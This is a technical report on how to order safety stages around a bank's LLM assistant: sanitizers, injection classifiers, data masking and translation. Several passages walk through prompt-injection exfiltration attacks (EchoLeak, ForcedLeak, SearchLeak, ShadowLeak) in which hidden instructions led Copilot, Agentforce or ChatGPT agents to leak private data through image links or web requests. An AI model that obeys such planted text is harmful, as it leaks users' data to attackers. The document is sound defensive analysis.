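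Severity scores don't settle the question either, because they estimate what an attacker could do. The usual scale runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft assumed that the damage could spread beyond Copilot itself and that an attacker might alter some data, while the government assumed neither. The Hacker News (2025) reports a score of 9.4 for ForcedLeak. Microsoft gave SearchLeak, which needed a click, only 6.5 but still labelled it critical. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the government's score was again 7.5.

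### Would a different order have been enough?

Varonis considers every weakness in the SearchLeak chain necessary, so the attack would have failed if the sanitizer had run before the browser displayed each piece of Copilot's answer. Varonis recommends this change, which should add little delay because a fixed rule that makes code display as plain text can run on a few characters at a time. But Copilot would still have followed instructions from a stranger's link, and another attacker might have found a different way to get the data out.

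A different order might have helped against EchoLeak. The injection classifier already ran before the model, so moving it would not have corrected its mistake, though it might have done better if it had received the worker's question along with the email. A link filter that ran after the display program worked out where each link led, but before the browser requested anything, would have recognised the outside address in the researchers' first version of the attack. The final version went through a Microsoft domain, so a filter that trusted all Microsoft domains could still have let it pass.

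Reordering the stages would not have prevented ForcedLeak. Salesforce could have added a filter to the form or to the records that the agent fetched, but Noma's report doesn't describe an existing filter that was in the wrong place. No order of stages would have revealed that a domain had a new owner, either.

Access rights mattered in all three cases. The agent in ForcedLeak needed only one lead's record but could look up the others. If it had been limited to that record, it could have leaked little beyond what the attacker had typed into the form. Reddy and Gujral similarly argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. But keeping outside messages apart from private documents would block some legitimate requests, such as checking whether a supplier's email agrees with the signed contract.

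Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the underlying combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An attack of this kind needs all three, so a developer can prevent it by removing any one. In another post, Willison argues that the way to send data out is generally the easiest to remove, and that a filter that stops 99% of attacks isn't good enough because attackers will look for the other 1%. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and a blocked email might alert the company, but sending another email takes almost no effort.

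The incidents support Willison's view, though stopping data from leaving was harder than it looked. Microsoft and Salesforce had both restricted images to a list of approved domains, and the restrictions failed three times. To make such a list reliable, a company also has to check who owns each domain and whether any service there will fetch another address on request. Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion in a table of eight defences against EchoLeak. They expect four to stop data from leaving without a click. Three of these control outgoing requests, and the fourth is human approval. Labelling the untrusted text is not among them. However, the table is based on reasoning, since Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments.

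Some assistants can also send data without a browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on users who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent visit the attacker's address, and the researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from ChatGPT's servers, so a policy in the user's browser could not have blocked it, and the user's employer might have had no record of it in its network logs.

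Blocking every route for sending data out would not stop an agent from following strangers' instructions. The agent might still give an employee false information or, as Noma warns, alter customer records. In August 2025, while working on ForcedLeak, Salesforce began requiring a person to confirm actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password before an agent took them. It described the change as a precaution against prompt injection in general. This requirement would not have prevented the leak that Noma demonstrated, because the agent only had to read records and display an image.

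## Masking personal data before or after the safety check

Marta's message contains her name and account number, which the bank may not want to share with other companies. If the bank masks the message first, every outside filter, model and log receives NAME-1 and ACCOUNT-1 instead. But a filter that runs after masking can't use the hidden details in its check, and running it before masking reveals them to the company that operates it.

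A bank that runs a filter on its own computers avoids this conflict, because it can check the original message, mask it, and then send it to an outside model. It could also keep both versions and use the appropriate one for each filter. A bank whose only filter is run by an outside company has to decide whether the personal data improves the check enough to justify sharing it.

### When safety depends on personal details

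The same advice can be safe for one customer and dangerous for another. In *GrandGuard*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected requests that are riskier for older people, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. Money is one of the paper's main categories. A younger adult can usually make a quick financial decision alone, but an older adult may be more vulnerable to scams.

Every unsafe request in their test stated or implied that the user was an older adult, yet five existing safeguards caught only 6% to 38% of these requests. Llama Guard 3 caught 36%, but after training on similar examples it correctly classified 96% of all requests, harmful and harmless, so the text it received already contained useful evidence. However, the harmless requests differed from the harmful ones in more than age, so these results don't show how much less accurate a guard would be if a masking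 tool removed only the age.

Output filters can have the same problem. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to questions about health and personal finance from three leading models of the time. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without information about the user and once with a profile. For users with several serious problems, such as debt, illness and isolation, the average rating of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the rater saw the profile. Kempermann and colleagues didn't validate the ratings against human judgments, and their profiles contained more than a masking tool would normally remove, so the two-point difference doesn't measure the effect of masking.

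A model that has a relevant detail may still fail to use it. Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, told six models that the user was a teenager and then asked for recommendations. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, gave unsuitable answers to 80% of ordinary requests for films and TV series, but to none of the requests about drugs, alcohol or sex. Adding the word "explicit" or "naughty" to the ordinary requests lowered its rate of unsuitable answers by up to 57 percentage points. The model seems to have responded more to alarming words than to the user's age.

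These were main models, not filters, but a guard model could behave the same way. Masking a detail makes a filter's verdicts worse only if the filter would otherwise have used that detail.

### Blank, typed and consistent placeholders

The loss also depends on what the masking tool puts in place of the original. A blank placeholder, such as [REDACTED], is the same for every value. A typed placeholder, such as [PERSON], gives the value's category. A consistent placeholder, such as the bank's NAME-1, stands for one particular value and replaces it every time it appears.

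The table shows three pairs of requests, and the bank should treat the two requests in each pair differently. In the first pair, the application also sends the filter the identity of the logged-in user.

| Original requests | Blank | Typed | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged in as Marta Oliveira. What is Marta Oliveira's address? *or* What is Rui Santos's address? | Logged in as [REDACTED]. What is [REDACTED]'s address? | Logged in as [PERSON]. What is [PERSON]'s address? | Logged in as NAME-1. What is NAME-1's address? *or* What is NAME-2's address? |
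| I am 15 *or* 45. How can I borrow €500? | I am [REDACTED]. How can I borrow €500? | I am [AGE]. How can I borrow €500? | I am AGE-1. How can I borrow €500? |
| Can I send €2,000 to Porto *or* Pyongyang? | Can I send €2,000 to [REDACTED]? | Can I send €2,000 to [PLACE]? | Can I send €2,000 to PLACE-1? |

Consistent placeholders solve the address problem because the filter only has to check whether two names match. In the earlier version of this example, it couldn't do this because it received the message without the login name.

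The masking tool also has to recognise different forms of the same name. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that gives "Andre Kowalczyk" the same label in capitals or lower case, but gives "Andre" alone a different one. Under that scheme, if Marta asked for "Marta's address", the filter would receive NAME-2 instead of the label for her full name, and might refuse to give her own address. A translation program that altered a label would also prevent a match.

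None of the three types helps with age or place, because the decision depends on the value itself. A broader label such as [UNDER 18] would give the filter enough information without revealing the exact age. For the transfer, the bank's payment program has the real destination and can check it against the sanctions on North Korea, so the bank doesn't have to rely on the filter.

The type of placeholder can also affect the main model. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* by giving multi-step reasoning problems to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model scored 0.70 out of 1 with consistent placeholders, 0.58 with typed ones and 0.52 with blank ones. Part of the difference may come from the scoring method, because the researchers restored the original names before scoring the answers, which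 is impossible if every name has become [REDACTED].

### Salesforce's Trust Layer

Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer is a commercial pipeline that masks data before it reaches an outside model. Salesforce described its stages in a 2023 post for developers:

1. *Retrieval* fills the blanks in the prompt template from a customer's record, such as the name and total spending.
2. *Grounding* adds information from other sources, such as recent orders.
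3. *Masking* replaces personal data with numbered placeholders such as PERSON_0 and temporarily stores the originals.
4. *Prompt defence* adds instructions at the start and end of the prompt, partly to protect against prompt injection.
5. The *model* generates an answer.
6. *Toxicity scoring* rates the answer for hate, violence and other harmful content.
7. *Unmasking* puts the originals back.

Salesforce's training module *Follow the Response Journey* confirms that toxicity scoring comes before unmasking. In its example, a reply about a credit card reaches the toxicity check with placeholders for the customer and the company, which unmasking then replaces with "Dennis Maxfield" and "Cumulus Financial".

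Unlike the bank, Salesforce masks after retrieval, so the search can use the customer's real name and the masking also covers names in the retrieved material. At the bank, a name in the forum post would reach the model unmasked.

Toxicity scoring doesn't necessarily block anything, since Salesforce returns the score to the application along with the answer. Developers also need to check which scale the score uses, because an overall score of 1 is the safest in the 2023 post but the most toxic in the training module. An application that used the wrong scale could accept toxic answers and reject safe ones.

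Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* gives two examples of masking that spoils an answer. In one, a user asks for help downloading an Amazon app. The masking tool replaces "Amazon" because it is a company name, so the model can't tell which app the user means. In the other, a user asks for a summary of a sales order, and the tool masks the ten-digit order number because it looks like a US phone number.

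Only the phone number mistake is a detection error, and a better tool could avoid it by recognising order numbers. "Amazon" is a company name, and the tool masked it because its settings required that. Fixing this problem requires someone to decide that company names can stay in this kind of request.

Salesforce has disabled masking for Agentforce "to improve performance and accuracy of agents", according to its *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025). Its *LLM Data Masking* adds that masking slows agents down and interferes with their planning and actions, and that many customers had reported less accurate answers. For example, an agent looking for accounts similar to a given one needs that account's details. Salesforce gives no figures for the loss of accuracy.

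Masking is still available for features that do one defined task. Salesforce's *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer* names Service Replies, which drafts answers to customers, and Work Summaries. Masking also applies to prompt templates that run outside Agentforce. For agents, Salesforce relies on access controls and on contracts that forbid model providers from keeping the data. Unlike masking, which keeps personal data from the model, these measures limit what happens to the data after the model receives it.

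### What an output filter misses before unmasking

A toxicity check can usually work without names, because an insult is still recognizable when NAME-1 replaces its target's name. But a check that runs before unmasking can't examine the text that unmasking adds.

Suppose the bank's model answers Marta with "Your address is ADDRESS-2", and ADDRESS-2 stands for another customer's address. Without the private table, the filter can't determine whose address it is. Once the bank has unmasked the answer, a simple program could compare the address with the one in Marta's record and block the answer.

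A masked value can also be offensive in itself. Salesforce can mask a database field based on its label, regardless of what the field contains. If someone has entered an insult as their name, the toxicity check would receive only a placeholder, and unmasking would then put the insult into the answer.

The order also affects whether a filter can catch stolen data, because a filter that looks for account numbers won't find any in a masked answer. If a planted instruction made the model put the placeholder ACCOUNT-1 into the address of an image, unmasking could restore the real number before Marta's browser requested the image. For the same reason, masking might not have prevented ForcedLeak, though Salesforce had already disabled masking in Agentforce by the time Noma reported the flaw.

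Protecting privacy doesn't always require running the safety check while personal data is still masked. In 2023, Salesforce's toxicity detector combined a list of rules with a model from the company's research group, so Salesforce could have run it on the unmasked answer without sending personal data to another company. A bank that uses an outside filter could run it on the masked answer and then apply its own rules to the unmasked version, such as one that might block any account number that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer.

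### Masking before or after an injection check

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes an application's requests to different models. Its *Policy Flow Builder* shows developers how to run several filters in sequence. In its example, Presidio masks personal data, and then a Lakera filter checks the message for prompt injection. The `pass_data` setting forwards the changed text, so the Lakera filter receives the masked version.

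Many planted instructions would still be recognisable. If a document tells the assistant to "send the statement to" a certain email address, masking replaces the address with EMAIL-1 but leaves the command, so a filter that looks for commands in documents can still find it. Masking does make it harder to judge whether the action is legitimate, because the filter can't see whether the address belongs to Marta, the bank or a stranger. If the filter's input also includes the address on Marta's account, using the same placeholder for identical addresses would at least show whether the two match.

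| Order | What the injection check receives | What the main model receives | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, then check | The masked text | The same masked text | The check can't use the hidden details |
| Check, then mask | The original text | Masked text that the filter hasn't checked | The filter's operator receives the personal data |

If masking comes after the safety check, a masking error could also change the meaning of a request the check has already approved, as a translation error could. The model might then misunderstand the customer, but that is less serious than an undetected attack.

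*PerceptFence* (2026), a design for an assistant that views a user's shared screen, uses the reverse order, checking what its policy allows before it redacts the extracted text and speech. Its placeholders are either blank or show only the type of data removed. With the second kind, two people on the screen would both become [PERSON].

LiteLLM users can change the order without meaning to. In a simple policy, LiteLLM runs all the filters in parallel, so the injection check presumably receives the original, unmasked message. If a developer moves the same two filters into the documented chain, the injection check receives masked text. LiteLLM's test function reports the result of each step, so the developer can run messages with invented personal data through both setups and compare the verdicts.

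### How often masking tools miss names

The examples so far assume that the masking tool finds all the personal data. Yashwant and colleagues tested this on 100 invented CVs containing 900 pieces of personal data. A set of fixed patterns caught 88.9% of them. It missed all 100 names of people who had given references, because a pattern can match the format of a phone number but not an unfamiliar name. Presidio, which also uses a language-processing model, caught all 900 pieces and added only about 0.04 seconds to requests that typically took nine seconds.

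These conditions were easy because the CVs averaged 523 characters, had the same layout and drew on a small pool of names. The researchers also had to give the tool a list of exceptions, because the model mistook "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person's name.

Presidio did much worse on real documents. California prosecutors must make an initial charging decision based on a police report that omits names and references to race. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested several masking tools on 1,067 police narratives and counted how many still contained at least one name.

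| Tool | Narratives with at least one missed name |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, the researchers' own tool | 2.1% |

Yashwant and colleagues counted individual pieces of data, while Walia and colleagues treated a document as a failure if the tool missed even one name. A tool that catches 95% of names, with independent errors, would miss at least one name in 71% of documents that contain 24 names each. Presidio could therefore have caught most of the names despite its result, but a bank still shouldn't assume that a long masked document is anonymous.

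The figure for bc2 may somewhat overstate its accuracy, since Walia and colleagues measured it on the same narratives they used to find and correct the tool's mistakes. The tool also masks text with GPT-4.1, a large OpenAI model. A bank that wanted similar accuracy might have to send the original text to another company's model, which would defeat much of the purpose of masking.

Even when masking works perfectly, the remaining text can contain clues to what was hidden. Walia and colleagues estimated how well a statistical model could rank arrested people within a county by how likely they were to be White, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.82 with all the information in the reports, 0.70 without the details that California requires prosecutors to hide, and 0.63 when the researchers also removed locations and further physical descriptions.

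Such clues weaken privacy, but they can help a safety filter. A customer who mentions a pension and grandchildren is probably an older adult, even if the masking tool has removed the age. Masking may therefore hide less from a filter in a long message than in the one-line requests in the earlier table.

People also disagree about what a tool should mask. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. The participants agreed with the researchers on 89.4% of the details that should always be hidden, but on only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. A more accurate detector wouldn't settle these disagreements, so the bank has to write its own rules about details such as company names and towns.

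### Whether masking changes a filter's verdicts

No published test appears to compare a guard model's verdicts on masked and unmasked versions of the same requests. Researchers have tested other kinds of models on masked text, but their results vary too much from task to task to provide an estimate for guard models.

The closest evidence comes from an older experiment on extremist posts. *Cloaked Classifiers* (Riabi, Mahamdi and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on original posts to rate how strongly each one urged its readers to act. The classifier scored 64.6 out of 100 on the original English test posts and between 62.6 and 65.2 on versions masked in five ways. Repeated training runs differed by about two points, so the experiment shows no clear effect from masking. But the 484 test posts contained only 326 masked items, so at least 158 posts were unchanged, and the overall score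 could hide a larger effect on the posts that did change.

Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, also found that masking had little effect. They trained three classifiers on original court documents to predict whether a country had violated human rights law. The average score was 0.85 out of 1 on the originals, 0.84 with either typed or blank placeholders, and 0.83 with random strings. They reached a similar conclusion for classifiers that sorted doctors' statements by purpose, such as asking about symptoms. In one of their medical examples, the tool replaced "54-year-old" with [DATE]. Losing the patient's age would hardly affect a classifier that identifies a sentence's purpose, but it could seriously impair a filter that judges whether advice is safe for the patient.

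Deußer and colleagues found much larger effects in both directions. They tested five language models on eleven sets of tasks, using consistent placeholders. On questions that the models had to answer from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. On questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, four of the five models did better with masked text, perhaps because it no longer contained names associated with false claims. Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was masked made no clear difference.

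Masking therefore does little harm when the answer depends on a text's general content, but a lot when it depends on particular names or values. A guard model faces both kinds of request. It can recognise a threat without the victim's name, but it may not recognise that a request for someone's address is harmful if the name is masked. Yashwant and colleagues leave the effect of placeholders on a model's output to future work.

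A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take requests with known correct verdicts, mask each one with blank, typed and consistent placeholders in turn, and count how many verdicts flip in each direction. They would have to report requests like those in the earlier table separately from ordinary ones like Marta's question about her fee. Requests where the masked detail matters are rare, so a guard could fail on all of them and still have a low overall flip rate.

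## Translating before or after the safety check

Translation replaces nearly every word of Marta's message, while masking changes only a few. The bank's assistant works in English, so its pipeline holds two versions of every message and every answer. A filter could check either version or both.

The choice depends partly on who receives the original. In the bank's pipeline, the main model receives only the English message, so an insult that disappears in translation never reaches it. A website that moderates comments may instead translate them only for an English filter, while other visitors read the originals. Those visitors can then see insults that the filter missed because the translation left them out.

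### What a filter receives in each order

The table applies to the bank, where the model works only in English and Marta reads only Portuguese.

| Text that the filter checks | What it contains that the model or Marta doesn't receive | What the filter can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's Portuguese message | Her own wording, including dialect, idiom and tone | Changes that the translation makes |
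| The English message | Nothing, because the model receives the same text | Anything the translation lost |
| Both messages | Her own wording | Neither version escapes, but the second check adds delay and false alarms |
| The model's English answer | The model's own wording | Changes that the translation back makes |
| The Portuguese answer | Nothing, because Marta reads the same text | Harmful wording that the translation removed |
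| Both answers | The model's own wording | Neither version escapes, at the same cost |

If the bank can run only one check in each direction, the obvious choices are the English message, which the model reads, and the Portuguese answer, which the customer reads. However, the bank may also need to act on what the customer originally wrote. For example, a customer in debt might hint at suicide with a phrase that the translation turns into a remark about being tired. The model would then answer an ordinary complaint, and only a check on the original could prompt the bank to offer help.

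This reasoning also assumes that the filter works equally well in both languages. A filter that works much better in English may be more accurate on an English translation than on the original, even if the translation loses some information.

### The evidence for translating first

Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested this on toxic comments. They compared three kinds of pipeline:

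1. A classifier checks the original text, and its training data came from the same source as the test.
2. A classifier checks the original text, but its training data came from somewhere else.
3. A translation system turns the text into English, and a classifier that supports English checks the result.

The test covered 17 languages and used ten public datasets of real posts and comments that people had labelled. The samples ranged from 500 texts in Hebrew to 21,000 in Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers used eight open classifiers and four translation systems: GPT-4o, two small open language models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B), and NLLB, a dedicated translation model. They also trained Llama further on translation and tested it again.

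They scored each pipeline by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one. A perfect pipeline scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the best score for each kind of pipeline in eight of the languages.

| Language | Original text, matching training data | Original text, other training data | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
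| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Kannada | – | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Matching data matters because a classifier learns what people called toxic in one particular collection. Those judgements depend on the subjects being discussed, the slang and how strict the labellers were. A classifier trained on French social media posts may therefore do worse on French video comments. In the six languages that had both kinds of classifier, the average score was 0.90 with matching data and 0.78 without. Translating first scored 0.89, almost as high as using matching data. The bank is unlikely to have thousands of labelled messages from Portuguese customers, so its realistic options are those in the last two columns.

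Translating first beat classifiers trained without matching data in 13 of 16 languages, tied with them in Hebrew, and lost to them in Arabic and Hindi. It beat classifiers trained with matching data in three of seven languages.

Translating first won in 13 of 16 languages, but four of those wins were in languages where both pipelines scored below 0.5, which is worse than a coin toss. There were six such languages, including Kannada, where neither score would be useful to a moderator. Five of the six came from the same dataset, so the cause may be its labels rather than the languages. In the other ten languages, translating first won nine times, which is a stronger result than 13 out of 16.

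Bell and colleagues also picked the best combination for each language after seeing the scores, and they had more combinations to pick from when they translated. This probably isn't the main reason translating first scored higher, though, because it still did so in 12 of 16 languages when they used one classifier for everything.

When the classifiers were held constant, translating helped more in languages with more text on the web and better translation systems. Bell and colleagues warn that translation could therefore widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages. But in six of the seven languages with the least text, translating and then using an ordinary classifier beat using Llama 3.1 8B as the judge.

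Language models with safety training also sometimes refused to translate toxic comments. The classifier would then receive the refusal instead of the comment, and would probably not flag it. Extra training in translation reduced refusals in every language. A moderator could also treat a refusal as a warning sign and send the original comment to a person for review.

The experiment is good evidence for moderators who have an ordinary toxicity classifier and no matching data. It is weaker evidence for the bank because it didn't include guard models, harmful requests to an assistant, or planted instructions.

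### How translation changes a message

Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) warn in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that translation systems can add, strengthen or hide toxic meaning. They cite a 2023 study by Costa-jussà and colleagues, and attribute the problem to biased training data and to hallucination, in which the system invents content. They say developers should treat translation as a design choice rather than neutral preparation of the text.

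Translating an idiom literally can remove a threat or add violence to harmless text. In Portugal, "Vou-te fazer a folha" is a threat that means roughly "I'll do you in", but its literal translation, "I'll make you the sheet", contains no threat. "Matar saudades" means to catch up with someone you have missed, but "matar" means "to kill", so a literal translation could make a customer's plan to visit her parents sound violent.

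Dialect can have the same effect with a single word. "Rapariga" means "girl" in Portugal but is an insult in parts of Brazil. A translator that assumes European Portuguese turns the Brazilian insult into "girl", and one that assumes Brazilian usage could turn a harmless sentence from Lisbon into an insult. A filter on the English text can't detect either error, because the translation doesn't record which country the writer came from.

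Mixed-language text is harder still, because the translator has to identify the language of each word. Many people write Hindi in Latin letters and mix it with English, as in "Mera account band mat karo" ("Don't close my account"). Here "mat" is Hindi for "don't", but it is also an English word, and a translator that treats it as English loses the negation.

Even a good translator sometimes has to resolve an ambiguity in the original. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point out that "queer" can be an insult or a word people use proudly about themselves. If the target language has one word for the insult and another for the neutral meaning, the translator must choose, and the filter then evaluates the translator's choice.

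Translation may occasionally help by removing features that cause a filter to make mistakes. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. A translator usually produces standard English, so it could prevent the same kind of false alarm for dialects of other languages. But it would also remove any real evidence that the dialect carried.

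### Whether multilingual filters make translation unnecessary

Commercial filters vary widely in the languages they cover, and so do the individual filters within one product.

| Filter | Languages |
|---|---|
| Bedrock, harmful content and prompt attacks (Standard tier) | 84, counting some alphabets separately |
| Bedrock, personal data | 17 |
| Bedrock, forbidden words | 3 |
| Bedrock, whether the documents support the answer | 3 |
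| Microsoft, harmful content | 8 |
| Google Model Armor, harmful content and prompt attacks | 9 |

The Bedrock figures come from AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, which warns that the filters are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. AWS has tuned the content filters for 17 of the 84 entries, including Portuguese, and has only tested them on the rest. Coverage has grown quickly, since AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) put the Standard tier at up to 60 languages. The older Classic tier covers three.

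Microsoft and Google both say that their filters can work in other languages but that the results may vary. Portuguese is on both companies' lists.

The bank may therefore need a different order for each filter. Bedrock's content filter can check Marta's Portuguese message directly. The filters for forbidden words and unsupported answers work only in English, French and Spanish, so the bank has to run them on the English versions. The filter for unsupported answers then checks whether the fee schedule supports the model's English answer, but no filter checks whether the Portuguese translation has the same meaning.

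A filter may also translate without the developer's knowledge. A March 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* mentions improvements to "the translation process" for non-English requests, which suggests Google's filter translates them itself. The bank would then have two English versions of Marta's message, one for the filter and one for the main model, which could differ.

Until February 2026, Model Armor skipped a request if it detected a language other than the one the developer had specified. If the bank had specified English because its assistant works in English, Model Armor would have skipped Marta's original Portuguese message. It now uses whatever language the developer specifies, so it would check her message as if it were in English.

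Independent tests of guard models give mixed results. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that a guard trained in English scored an average of 64 out of 100, while a version of the same model with multilingual training scored 82. The score counts both missed harm and false alarms. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard for English and ten Indian languages that scored only about 0.01 out of 1 lower in the Indian languages than in English. However, *SingGuard* (2026) found that several other guards missed many unsafe requests in languages other than English, although their alarms were usually correct.

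Many of these tests use translated text. The 17-language test set in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) consists of translated English data, and *AprielGuard* (2025) also used machine translation to make its tests. Sabadin and colleagues object that such tests measure how a guard handles translated text, "which is not how people speak". The tests are therefore better evidence about the bank's Portuguese answer, which is translated from English, than about Marta's own message.

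Sabadin and colleagues tested whether five open systems could distinguish hateful statements without slurs or swear words from harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as one that quotes an insult to condemn it. Native speakers had written or checked the sentences. The table gives AUC for two of the systems and balanced accuracy for native speakers, which are comparable measures for yes-or-no decisions.

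| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Portuguese | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Both guards performed almost as well in Portuguese as in English, so translating Marta's message first could help only a little and might make the results worse. It also wouldn't solve the false alarm problem, since PolyGuard flagged 61% of the harmless sentences in English, compared with 64% in Portuguese.

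In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, the guards performed close to chance, and a larger model didn't help much. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raised the average score in the other nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but raised the Arabic score only from 0.55 to 0.59 and left the Hindi score at 0.54. Translating first could help substantially in these languages if the translator handles them well, but Sabadin and colleagues didn't test that.

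Their test is also stricter than everyday use, because the guards usually judge requests to an AI model, not hate speech, and the test sentences follow templates. (The three researchers are connected to a company that sells moderation software, though they didn't test its product.) The choice of test makes a large difference. One toxicity classifier scored 0.92 on Arabic posts in Bell and colleagues' experiment, while a later version scored 0.56 on the Arabic sentences here.

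So the bank probably doesn't need to translate Portuguese for the filter. If it also stopped translating for the main model, there would be only one version of each text to check, but the model's own safety training would have to work in Portuguese. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models' safeguards tend to be slightly weaker outside English, with the weakest results on jailbreaks. For a less well-supported language, the bank should run the same messages through the filter with and without translation. Where the two verdicts differ, a person who speaks the language could decide.

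### Translation and masking

The bank translates Marta's message before masking it, so the translation program receives her name and account number. If another company runs that program, masking comes too late to keep the data from that company. The bank could mask first, but the masking tool would then have to work in Portuguese, and the translation program would have to leave the placeholders intact.

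Masking tools often support fewer languages than safety filters do. Bedrock's content filters cover Czech, Turkish and Ukrainian, but its personal-data filters don't. A bank that saw Ukrainian listed for the content filters might wrongly assume that Bedrock would also find Ukrainian customers' names. Salesforce developers have to specify which languages a request contains. According to Salesforce's *Specify Languages and Locales with Models API*, leaving some out makes both masking and toxicity scoring less effective. *Access Models API with Apex* tells developers to check first that masking supports their language and region.

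Translating first solves only part of this problem. An English masking tool may recognise a Portuguese name in an English sentence, but translation doesn't change the format of a Portuguese tax number. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists six types of data that the basic personal-data setting looks for, including US social security and taxpayer numbers but no European equivalents. Developers have to use the advanced setting to add others. Translation can also hide a name. "Oliveira" means "olive tree" in Portuguese, and if the translator rendered Marta's surname that way, the masking tool probably wouldn't recognise it.

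The opposite order puts the placeholders at risk. Even in the bank's present pipeline, they have to come through one translation unchanged, because the pipeline translates the answer back into Portuguese before unmasking it. "Name" is "nome" in Portuguese, so a translator might change NAME-1 to NOME-1. The private table has no entry for NOME-1, so Marta would read "Olá, NOME-1". Swapping two placeholders in a sentence about who had paid whom would be worse, because unmasking would put real names in the wrong places and the result would look normal.

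The developers of AprielGuard took a similar precaution when they translated their test conversations. They left the English labels for the user's and the assistant's turns untranslated so that the guard wouldn't confuse the speakers. The bank could use placeholders that don't resemble words and have a short program check that each one appears the same number of times before and after translation. This check would catch a changed placeholder such as NOME-1, but not two placeholders that had been swapped.

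### Translators that follow instructions

Many translation programs now run on large language models, so they are open to prompt injection too. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) tests for this weakness in all the language pairs of a major translation competition.

Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that Google Translate's new Advanced mode sometimes answered a question in the text instead of translating it. This seemed to happen only with certain languages, and didn't happen in the older Classic mode. Google had not commented at the time. The examples were harmless, but they show that the text can determine what the translator produces.

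The bank therefore has a second model, the translator, that an attacker could instruct. If the translator follows an instruction in a message, its output may not contain that instruction, so a filter placed after it may miss an attack that a check on the original could still find. The risk is smaller when the main model receives the same English text as the filter, because the filter can then at least check what the model will act on. The risk is greater for a website that publishes the original, since an attacker might get the translator to give the filter a harmless translation of a harmful post.

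Translating the answer back into Portuguese adds another risk. The model's English answer may quote an instruction from the forum post, and the translator could follow it after an output filter has approved the English answer. A filter on the Portuguese answer would at least check what the translator produced.

The bank could avoid most of this by using an older type of system that only translates, but that might reduce accuracy. In Bell and colleagues' experiment, the best translated pipeline in each of the 17 languages used a language model rather than NLLB, the only system built purely for translation.

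## When one defence changes what the next one receives

Like masking and translation, a defence can change the text that a filter checks, for example by deleting suspicious sentences from a document. If the bank runs several defences, an edit by one can change the result of another.

### Checking in sequence and in parallel

When defences run in sequence, each one receives the text the previous one passes on, including any edits. When they run in parallel, they all receive the same text, and the application usually blocks it if any of them flags it.

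If the defences only allow or block messages, running them in sequence or in parallel gives the same final verdict, but the two arrangements differ in speed and computation. Suppose three checks take 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 seconds. A message that passes all three waits 1.2 seconds in sequence but only 0.5 seconds in parallel, the time of the slowest check. However, a sequence can stop at the first block, so a check that needs little computation can avoid the need to run a more demanding one, whereas in parallel every check starts on every message.

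Amazon Bedrock checks in parallel. According to AWS, a guardrail runs all its filters on the input at once to reduce the delay.

Checks that run in parallel can't use one another's results. Even if Bedrock's personal-data filter finds Marta's name, the content filter still receives the original message. LiteLLM's chain masks the text before checking it for injection. To give Bedrock's content filter masked text in the same way, the bank would have to mask the message before sending it to Bedrock. Similarly, a filter that runs at the same time as a base64 decoder doesn't receive the decoded text.

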